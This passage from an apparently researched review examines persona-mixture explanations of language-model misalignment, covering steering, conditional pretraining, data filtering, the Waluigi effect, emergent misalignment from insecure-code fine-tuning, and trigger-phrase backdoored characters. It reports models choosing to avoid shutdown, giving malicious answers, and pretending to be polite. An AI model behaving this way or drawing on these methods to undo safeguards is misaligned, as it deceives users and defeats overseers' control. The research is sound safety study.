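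Suppose a model can give a hostile, neutral or friendly answer. In the mixture, P₋ gives hostile answers 90% of the time, P₊ gives friendly answers 90% of the time, and both give neutral answers otherwise. Steering changes only the weights on P₋ and P₊. In the model with a direction, steering multiplies the odds of hostile against neutral and the odds of neutral against friendly by the same factor. The table compares the mixture and the direction at the steering strength that makes hostile and friendly answers equally likely.

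| Model | Hostile | Neutral | Friendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both, without steering | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.899 |
| Mixture, halfway | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Direction, halfway | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

In both models, the log-odds of hostile against friendly can rise along exactly the same straight line, so the models can be told apart only by the neutral answers. Yes-or-no questionnaires have no neutral answer, so the good fit that Bigelow and colleagues found can't be used to choose between the models.

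The results on individual tokens fit a direction better than a mixture of two components. In the simplified network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies each token's probability by its own exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities. As the steering strength m increases, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall, until a few tokens dominate. They also observed such peaks in real models. If steering only moved weight from one component to another, every next-token probability would move steadily from its value in the first to its value in the second, with no peak. A mixture of many components could still produce peaks.

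Side effects also make it harder to treat steering as a simple change of prior. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, in that steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B while steering towards B weakened A. *Stories in Space* (2026) also found that steering for sadness affected how strongly a model represented anger.

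The asymmetry is a bigger problem than the side effects alone. If steering towards A only raised the weight of all texts that show A, it would make B more common exactly when A and B tend to occur together, and steering towards B would then also make A more common. The geometric argument of Bigelow and colleagues implies the same symmetry, because it uses the same direction to detect a concept and to steer it. Both versions are therefore contradicted if steering towards A makes B more common while steering towards B makes A less common, provided the measurements capture the intended behaviours.

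Successful steering does not identify the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a direction to which the later layers do not respond leaves the output unchanged, so many different vectors can have the same effect. They tested this on five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B by adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector. The measured trait differed by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible.

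Vectors built by two different methods produced similar outputs even when they pointed in very different directions. In one case the cosine between them was −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. This comparison is less convincing than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that barely affect a trait also produce similar outputs.

A failure to steer is also weak evidence that a component is absent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked well for some, such as continents, but had almost no effect on concepts related to whether a number is odd or even. According to the paper, this happens because a model can represent a concept in a form that a single added direction does not carry through to its output. An undesired component could likewise remain in a model and respond to prompts even though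 the steering vector meant to control it has no effect.

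## Labelling or removing undesired text before training

Steering and prompting act on a finished model, but a developer who controls the training text can intervene earlier, because in Wolf and colleagues' account the prior weight α is the total share of the ill-behaved sources. The developer can label the undesired text, so that the model learns both components and how to choose between them, or remove it. If any undesired component that keeps some weight can return, removal seems safer, provided that removing the text also removes the component.

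### Labelling the components

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a form of labelling called conditional training. They split each training document into segments, which were sentences for prose and lines for computer code. An automatic scorer rated every segment, and a marker in front of the segment recorded whether its score reached a threshold ("good") or not ("bad"). The model then learned to predict the marked text in the usual way, by maximising

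ln P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …) = Σᵢ [ln P(cᵢ | earlier text) + ln P(xᵢ | earlier text, cᵢ)]

where xᵢ is a segment and cᵢ its marker. The first term trains the model to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad, and the second trains it to write both kinds. After a prompt s, the next segment x therefore follows a mixture whose components have names:

P(x | s) = wP(x | s, bad) + (1 − w)P(x | s, good), with w = P(bad | s)

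If the model predicts the marker itself, a hostile prompt raises w, the weight on the undesired component, as in any mixture. In use, the developer supplies the good marker instead, which sets w to zero whatever the prompt contains. The undesired component is still in the model, but the program never samples from it.

This protection depends on the scorer's accuracy. Suppose that after a very hostile prompt 99% of the sentences in the training data are bad, and that the scorer wrongly marks one bad sentence in fifty as good. Then 0.0198/(0.0198 + 0.01) ≈ 66% of the sentences marked good in that context are bad. After a neutral prompt, where 1% of sentences are bad, the same error rate makes only 0.02% of the sentences marked good bad. The "good" distribution is therefore still a mixture with a small undesired part, which a prompt can enlarge. With this error rate, the protection requires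 an attacker's prompt to supply only ln 50 ≈ 3.9 more units of evidence.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of text generated without a prompt was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. If we loosely treat these averages as prior weights, the reduction corresponds to ln 12.8 ≈ 2.6 units of evidence, less than half of what one sentence provides when β = 6. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the generated text, so the errors in the example above would not show up in these figures.

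Labelling from the start worked better than labelling late. On a second task, which was to avoid personal information such as email addresses, a model that saw markers throughout training (conditional pretraining) scored 0.0013, where lower is better. A model that saw markers only in the second half of its training scored 0.0018, and one that saw them only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. Leaving out the worst documents also reduced undesired output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

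Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for adversarial prompts over ten rounds. Conditional training kept the scores up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining did, but they were still rising after the last round. This may be partly because the marker came before the adversary's text rather than directly before the answer, so it worked somewhat like a fixed instruction that a later prompt can outweigh.

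*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a tag only into unsafe text, at random positions amounting to 5% of the length. A model that has learned this pattern well gives the tag a probability of roughly 0.05w at each position, where w is the model's probability that the text is unsafe, given the text so far. Dividing the tag's probability by 0.05 therefore estimates w, and a search procedure can discard continuations for which this estimate is high.

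*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when such tags, along with refusals and rewritten versions of harmful passages, enter the training of a model with 1.7 billion weights. The model was safest under the search procedure if these interventions began at the start of training, but under ordinary sampling if they began after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. Early interventions also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's final layer, but only the search procedure used this directly.

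### Adding toxic text on purpose

A more radical idea is to raise α deliberately so that the undesired component is easier to suppress. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with a tiny transformer that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions, so the features' directions necessarily overlapped. When a group of features was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped more with the others, so steering along them would also disturb unrelated features.

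They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus between 0% and 25% of text from the forum 4chan. A linear classifier recognised toxic text slightly better from the activations of the 25% model than from those of the 0% (clean) model. The next table compares the clean model with the 10% model under steering. An automatic rating service scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. A higher prediction loss on ordinary web text means more damage to general ability.

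| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

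Without steering, the model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, as expected from a higher α. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. The clean model with strong steering and the 10% model with medium steering had about the same loss, and the clean model was slightly less toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The lowest toxicity scores in the table came with by far the highest loss.

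The benefit also appeared after DPO, the preference training that Su and colleagues used too. The toxicity score on Toxigen was then 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was under two points. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% forum text and rose beyond that, but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment. Their models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, so a control with the same amount of extra clean text would be useful.

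The toxic text alone gave no protection against an automated attack that optimises prompts. The attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5% respectively, but the difference between these two lower rates could be due to chance.

Components that are easier to tell apart help the attacker in Behavior Expectation Bounds, but they help the defender in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The two claims are compatible because β measures how much the components' outputs differ, while the classifiers measure how clearly the activations represent toxicity. But if adding toxic text to the training data increases both, it makes the model safer only while the developer steers it, and anyone who obtains the weights can leave the steering out.

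### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removal instead. They filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final one. The other filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

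They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to such threats. They excluded questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. The unfiltered model answered 43% correctly and the filtered models 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored at chance level. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

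The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on the missing subject more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Still, 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and suspect that an attacker would find suitable text harder to get than computing power.

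Filtered models still did well on questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. An additional safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of the filtered subject prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

Filters for whole documents miss hazardous passages in otherwise harmless texts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. These fractions measure how much worse a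 model becomes at imitating the removed text, which the bound of Su and colleagues does not specify.

### Absent knowledge and absent behaviour

Filtering dangerous facts out of the training data need not change the weight of the mixture component that complies with dangerous requests, so the model may still answer them. But its answers will be wrong, and wrong instructions are usually less harmful.

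Prompts do little to make up for facts a model lacks. Suppose a dangerous answer requires ten separate facts, and a model without them guesses each from four equally plausible options. The complete answer then has a probability of 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. With twenty facts, it is about one in a trillion. A prompt that makes the model eager to help doesn't improve these odds. Each missing fact adds ln 4 ≈ 1.4 to ln 1/α, so α shrinks as the answer gets longer, just as it does for the model that tosses its coin again before every sentence. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt much shorter than the missing information will work, which is consistent with the result with the helpful passages.

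Rudeness and deception require no such facts. A model can compose an insult from ordinary vocabulary and a general understanding of what hurts people, and it needs both for polite conversation. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for propensities such as toxicity or attempted compliance with harmful requests. In their tests of models from *Safety Pretraining*, removing harmful text did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning.

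Li and colleagues' clean model supports this distinction. It was trained without forum text, yet its continuations on Toxigen scored 41 for toxicity, against 49.5 for the 10% model. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This may be because its training data contained no harmful requests followed by a refusal or a warning, so it continued the text.

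Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one. A model apparently needs to recognise a subject to refuse questions about it, but does not need to know much about it.

### Filtering or adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly tested whether changing the training data can remove a behaviour. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI systems in the training data. The evaluation described situations in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

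| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% text on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% text on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removal reduced the behaviour but left much of it in place, presumably because stories about people also contain self-preservation and deceit. Adding good examples was much more effective. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, which could explain part of the improvement on those questions. However, the improvement was just as clear on the textbook questions, for which no documents had been written. Each question had two options, so random choice would give 50%, and the 51% is not evidence of a strong misaligned tendency.

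The difference persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with aligned examples did so 9% of the time. The model that had read additional text about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues connect this with Li and colleagues' finding that exposure to a behaviour can make it easier to correct. Because of the cost, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

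The good examples gave more weight to the desired component in situations involving an AI assistant, but they did not remove the undesired one. Many even described an AI that considers a misaligned action before rejecting it. We also learn little from a single two-option question about how much evidence would bring the undesired component back.

Models trained on known proportions of undesired text would test the theory better than Llama 2 did, because the experimenter sets the proportion instead of estimating α from a curve. Raising the toxic share from 5% to 25% raises the prior log-odds by about 1.8. With the β of 1 to 2 that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the base version of Llama 2, the misaligning prompt should then become one or two sentences shorter. The share of bad sources in the training data would be a poor guide to α if the prompt length hardly changed, or if a model trained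 without any toxic text needed a prompt only slightly longer. The second outcome is quite plausible, given how toxic the clean model is.

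## Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly harmful: reweighted or damaged personas

If a model can write in the voice of many personas, training it to write as a good one might also make a bad one easier to bring out. Nardo made this claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* in March 2023, a month before the first version of Wolf and colleagues' theory. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Later experiments found that a small amount of harmful training data can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects. A leading explanation is that the training shifts weight between personas.

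### The Waluigi effect

Nardo describes a language model as simulating many text-producing processes at once, each with a weight that the prompt changes roughly by Bayes' rule. In this view, the model is a mixture whose components are personas. The Waluigi effect is the claim that once a model has been trained to have a desirable property, it is easier to elicit the exact opposite.

Nardo offers three explanations. First, rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. For example, a forum that bans a topic has probably had trouble with it. Second, a character takes a long description, but its opposite can then be specified by reversing a few traits. Third, fiction usually pairs a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits. In each case, a text about politeness is evidence both for sincerely polite personas and for personas that only pretend to be polite.

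Suppose a model has a weight of 0.9 on openly rude personas, 0.09 on sincerely polite ones and 0.01 on ones that only pretend to be polite. If training eliminates only the openly rude personas, the sincere ones end up with 0.9 and the pretenders with 0.1. The pretenders' weight has risen tenfold, even though the model is now far more polite and sincere personas still outweigh pretenders nine to one.

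Nardo concludes that RLHF cannot eliminate deceptive personas and may be making chatbots worse. The example supports the first claim, because training can't separate two personas that give the same answers. The second claim depends on training favouring pretenders over sincere personas, and a commenter objected that the essay doesn't explain why it would. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) treats this claim as separate from the effect.

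Nardo also claims that long conversations tend to end with the bad persona in control. A pretender often behaves well, so a polite reply is only weak evidence against it, whereas a single bad reply rules out a persona that never behaves badly. Commenters showed that this asymmetry is not enough to support the claim. Suppose the sincere persona is always polite, the pretender is polite half the time, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. Every polite reply doubles the odds of the sincere persona, so the chance of ever seeing a bad reply approaches 50%, not 100%. More generally, a persona's weight stays the same on average while the model generates its own text. A pretender with a prior weight of 0.001 can therefore take over in at most one conversation in a thousand.

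A limited context window weakens this argument, because old polite replies drop out of view. If the window holds ten replies, the pretender's odds in the commenters' example never fall below 1 to 1,024, so a bad reply must come eventually. But once the window is full of polite replies, the wait averages about 2,000 more replies, or about two million if the pretender's prior weight is 0.001. In the discussion, Nardo accepted that such takeovers are not inevitable.

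The evidence for the effect was thin. Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not turn polite again, the finding by Perez and colleagues that RLHF made some undesired behaviours more common, and the success of jailbreaks. None of these is a comparison of how much prompting a model needs to misbehave before and after training for a good trait. The Llama 2 experiments, which Wolf and colleagues used to support their similar conjecture that RLHF raises β, included such a comparison, and the chat model needed more prompting to misbehave than the base model did.

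### Narrow training, broad harm

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer case of training that brings out a bad persona, although their training data were themselves harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security holes. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

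A mixture of personas would behave like this if training examples served as evidence about who is writing. The prior odds of the undesired persona would then change by the reweighting rule, with the training data D in place of the prompt:

α′ / (1 − α′) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(D) / P₊(D)

If insecure code is twice as likely from a malicious persona as from a helpful one, twenty examples of it multiply the odds of the malicious persona by about a million. The new weight α′ applies to later conversations on any subject, and a malicious persona gives harmful answers about health and politics as well as code.

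But insecure code could also come from someone who is careless about security and otherwise decent. If the careless and malicious personas predict the fine-tuning data equally well, fine-tuning can't change the ratio of their weights from what it was after pretraining. The account therefore predicts broad harm only if the model learned in pretraining that people who write such code are often malicious in other ways.

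The persona explanation also predicts that the harm depends on what the user asked for. If the user explicitly requests insecure code, a helpful persona writes it too, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that other researchers have confirmed this. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned when the prompts asked for it. This strongly supports a change in persona, because the code was the same and its content alone cannot explain the difference.

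### Finding the personas inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

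A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the fine-tuning must do more than undo safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is one number per answer and contains no malicious text to imitate. This is easier to explain if the model can already write as a malicious persona. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and in that reasoning some of the misaligned versions mentioned taking on such a persona, for example a "bad boy".

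Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time. The team trained it on middle-layer activations from a sample of pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then selected the 1,000 features whose average activation on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They steered the model with each of these and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

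The strongest of the ten features is most active on pretraining texts that quote morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

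Steering with the ten features works partly because Wang and colleagues chose them for their effect on misalignment. Its success also doesn't show whether the features are components of a mixture or directions along which behaviour varies. The features' responses to villains and sarcasm are stronger evidence, because Wang and colleagues did not select for those responses.

However, a single undesired component does not explain these results. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. Each training set also produced its own pattern of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any one feature. If the model is a mixture, fine-tuning seems to raise the weights of several undesired personas by different amounts.

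### How much data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, whereas insecure code had to make up 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring such features could therefore reveal a problem before ordinary tests do.

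A mixture predicts a threshold of this kind. If each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the undesired persona by ten and each good answer multiplies them by about a half, like the rude and polite sentences in the earlier example, the two effects balance when about 22% of the answers are flawed. But if training followed Bayes' rule exactly, 6,000 examples would shift practically all the weight to the undesired persona even if only 25% were flawed. The observed misalignment near the threshold was mild.

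Reversing the damage took little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Using correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

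The quick recovery suggests that the desired persona was still available and only needed more weight. If fine-tuning simply added up evidence from equally informative examples, 140 good ones could not outweigh 6,000 bad ones. Evidently it doesn't, perhaps because recent examples have more influence. Such an easy correction may also leave the undesired personas in place, so that a later prompt or another round of training could bring them back.

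### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend this explanation to the training of AI assistants in general. In their account, a model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining. Later training, such as supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, raises the weight of personas that would have given the training answers and lowers the weight of those that would not. The result is still a distribution over versions of "the Assistant", the character the model replies as, and each conversation narrows it further. On this view, a prompt with many examples of compliance works because it gives overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. Arora and colleagues explain such prompts the same way.

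Some of the evidence comes from unexpected effects of training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on many statements that an AI assistant with a certain name replies in German. When told to respond as that assistant, it replied in German, although its training included no examples of such replies. Both results make sense if training changes how the model represents the speaker.

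Evidence from inside the networks also supports the view that developers select and refine an existing persona rather than build one from nothing. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks how strongly a model writes as its usual Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues note a possible bias in such evidence, since features that survive from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

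The behavioural evidence is less specific. Assistants sometimes write about "our ancestors", as if they were human themselves. When a Claude model was given the start of a reply that implied a secret goal, it named making paperclips as the goal, which is standard in stories about dangerous AI. A model could pick up such phrases from its training text without having a stable character.

Some observations seem to contradict the persona selection model. Assistants have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, contradicted themselves within a few lines, and complied with harmful requests that came with a meaningless string of characters. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can account for almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a persona.

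Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only a Bayesian update. They also leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain all of an assistant's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference. Training the Assistant had therefore affected text in the user's voice, so the model does not keep the two speakers entirely separate. A chat model would have to do so to escape Wolf and colleagues' assumption that the user's sentences are evidence about the assistant.

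### Training a character directly

If fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful by changing its persona, training on an openly bad character should have a stronger effect than training on wrong answers. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three subjects as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one or a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. They trained copies of the two models on these answers and other copies on the wrong advice that Wang and colleagues had used.

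The copies trained on evil answers became clearly misaligned, but their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Those trained on wrong advice scored lower on that test and had misalignment scores near zero. Lost knowledge therefore does not explain the misalignment. A mixture of personas also explains why wrong advice caused less misalignment, because careless or ignorant personas give wrong advice too but rarely express malice.

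Emergent misalignment is puzzling because the training data contain no open malice. The model in this experiment was trained on thousands of openly malicious answers, so it is less surprising that it is malicious elsewhere. The near-zero result for wrong advice also contrasts with the strong effect in GPT-4o. The models and training settings were different, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

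In another experiment, Su, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 500 bad answers to questions with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. The models showed the bad character when the trigger was present, and otherwise the character stayed near its original level. Fine-tuning on bad characters also made models far more likely to comply with harmful requests framed to suit those characters. Qwen's activations moved further along a direction for evil when the answers were more evil. Su, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not show that the direction causes the behaviour.

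### Are the personas themselves damaged?

In all these explanations, fine-tuning changes which persona the model writes as but leaves the personas intact. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent personas and keep them distinct. They call this persona-model collapse and regard it as an addition to reweighting.

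They fine-tuned one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on insecure code, and another copy of each on secure code as a control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. Alignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 90 to between 42 and 68 after training on insecure code.

Each copy then answered 30 items from a questionnaire about moral judgements while playing 100 different personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The ratings ran from 0 to 5. Costa and Vicente repeated every question ten times, which gave about 30,000 ratings per copy. They used two summary measures:

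- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on an item, averaged over all items. It is high when different personas answer differently.
- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question by the same persona. It is high when the answers are stable.

The next table includes results from repeating the experiment with a personality questionnaire. The KL divergence measures how much the overall distribution of ratings differs from those of the original models. Its value in the first column comes from comparing the original models with each other.

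| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o ratings at the ends of the scale, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o ratings at the ends of the scale, personality questionnaire | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| KL divergence, average of four families | 0.19 bits | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Change in robustness, average of four families | – | −60% | −75% |

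After training on insecure code, the models used the ends of the scale much more often, so their personas expressed fewer degrees of opinion. Their answers were also less stable, but training on secure code caused much of this instability too. The percentages understate the difference, because robustness is the inverse of the typical variation between repeated answers. A 60% loss of robustness makes that variation 2.5 times as large, and a 75% loss makes it four times as large.

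Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice had similar but much weaker effects in two Qwen models. It raised susceptibility by 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small relative to their uncertainty. Insecure code raised it by an average of 70%, but with more aggressive training settings.

A general loss of ability does not seem to explain the results. None of the four families had a statistically detectable loss on 228 general knowledge questions. All three versions of GPT-4o gave the correct number in all 300 trials of a simple table-reading task that required the same kind of short answer. But in Qwen3, the coherence of free answers fell from 99 to 46 after training on secure code and to 51 after training on insecure code, so some of the damage in that model comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

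### What reweighting can and cannot explain

Less stable answers are consistent with both reweighted and damaged personas. If one persona would choose a rating of 2 and a malicious one would choose 5, a model that gives similar weight to both will switch between 2 and 5. A damaged persona would also give unstable answers.

The higher susceptibility is harder to explain by reweighting. If fine-tuning mixes the same malicious persona, with weight w, into every role the model plays, each role's average rating moves a fraction w of the way towards the malicious persona's rating, so the differences between roles shrink by the factor 1 − w. But Costa and Vicente found that these differences grew in all four families. Reweighting could still explain this if w varies between roles. Their sampling method may also contribute because it strongly favours the most likely rating, so some roles may flip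 to the malicious rating while others keep their original ratings.

Yet the increase also fits poorly with the collapse account, because if the model confused its personas with one another, their answers should become more alike. Costa and Vicente instead interpret the change as coarser expression, a narrower kind of damage than "collapse" suggests, in which a mild disagreement between two personas becomes a complete one.

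They also looked inside Qwen3, using 1,000 personas and recording the activations at the end of each persona's description. To measure how many directions the personas vary along, they used the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along perpendicular directions. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and the ratio falls when the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. At the last layer, training on insecure code left the ratio 10.5% below the original model's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point. Costa and Vicente trained each version once, so they can't tell how much the result varies between runs.

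Moving every persona by the same amount in an evil direction leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift cannot explain the decline. But the personas may move by different amounts. In the example with ten equal variances, if unequal movement doubles one of them, the ratio falls from 10 to 11²/13 ≈ 9.3, or by about 7%, even though no variation between personas has disappeared. The measurement therefore doesn't exclude reweighting, which Costa and Vicente note can be more complex than a uniform shift.

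Their comparison of moral profiles is better evidence against simple reweighting. Without role-play, the original models rated care and fairness higher than authority and purity. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated all four highly, and Qwen3 did so to a lesser extent. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Mixing the usual assistant with such a character can't produce the new profile, because each average rating in the mixture must lie between the assistant's rating and the character's. Enough weight on the toxic character to raise purity to near the top of the scale would also lower care and fairness.

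This argument rules out only the eight toxic characters tested, which included a vengeful prison guard and a corrupt gang enforcer. None was mainly sarcastic, although several of the features that Wang and colleagues found respond to sarcasm. A persona that agrees with every statement could also produce uniformly high ratings. Qwen3.5 became clearly misaligned after training on insecure code but kept a varied profile, so emergent misalignment does not require this kind of damage.

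Costa and Vicente cite another difficulty for the idea of a general switch to an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful responses afterwards. This relationship was different when they prompted a model to play an evil persona, so fine-tuning does not simply reproduce the effect of such a prompt. Harmful behaviour therefore seems to depend on how a question relates to the training examples as well as on which persona is answering.

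Damage alone explains other findings poorly. It doesn't explain why training on insecure code causes broad harm when the user didn't request insecure code, but not when the user did. It also doesn't predict that the features controlling the harm respond to villains and sarcasm, although Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona feature could also reflect a failure to keep personas coherent. A damaged model might give erratic answers, but damage alone doesn't explain why so many of them are malicious.

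Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could separate the two processes by combining harmful fine-tuning with a second training objective that preserves the model's answers in other roles. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other personas stayed intact, this would show that reweighting can occur without collapse. Given the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues observed, a complementary test would be to repeat the questionnaires after realigning a model with a few benign examples. If the personas remained coarse and unstable after the malicious answers had disappeared, that would be evidence of damage that reweighting does not repair.
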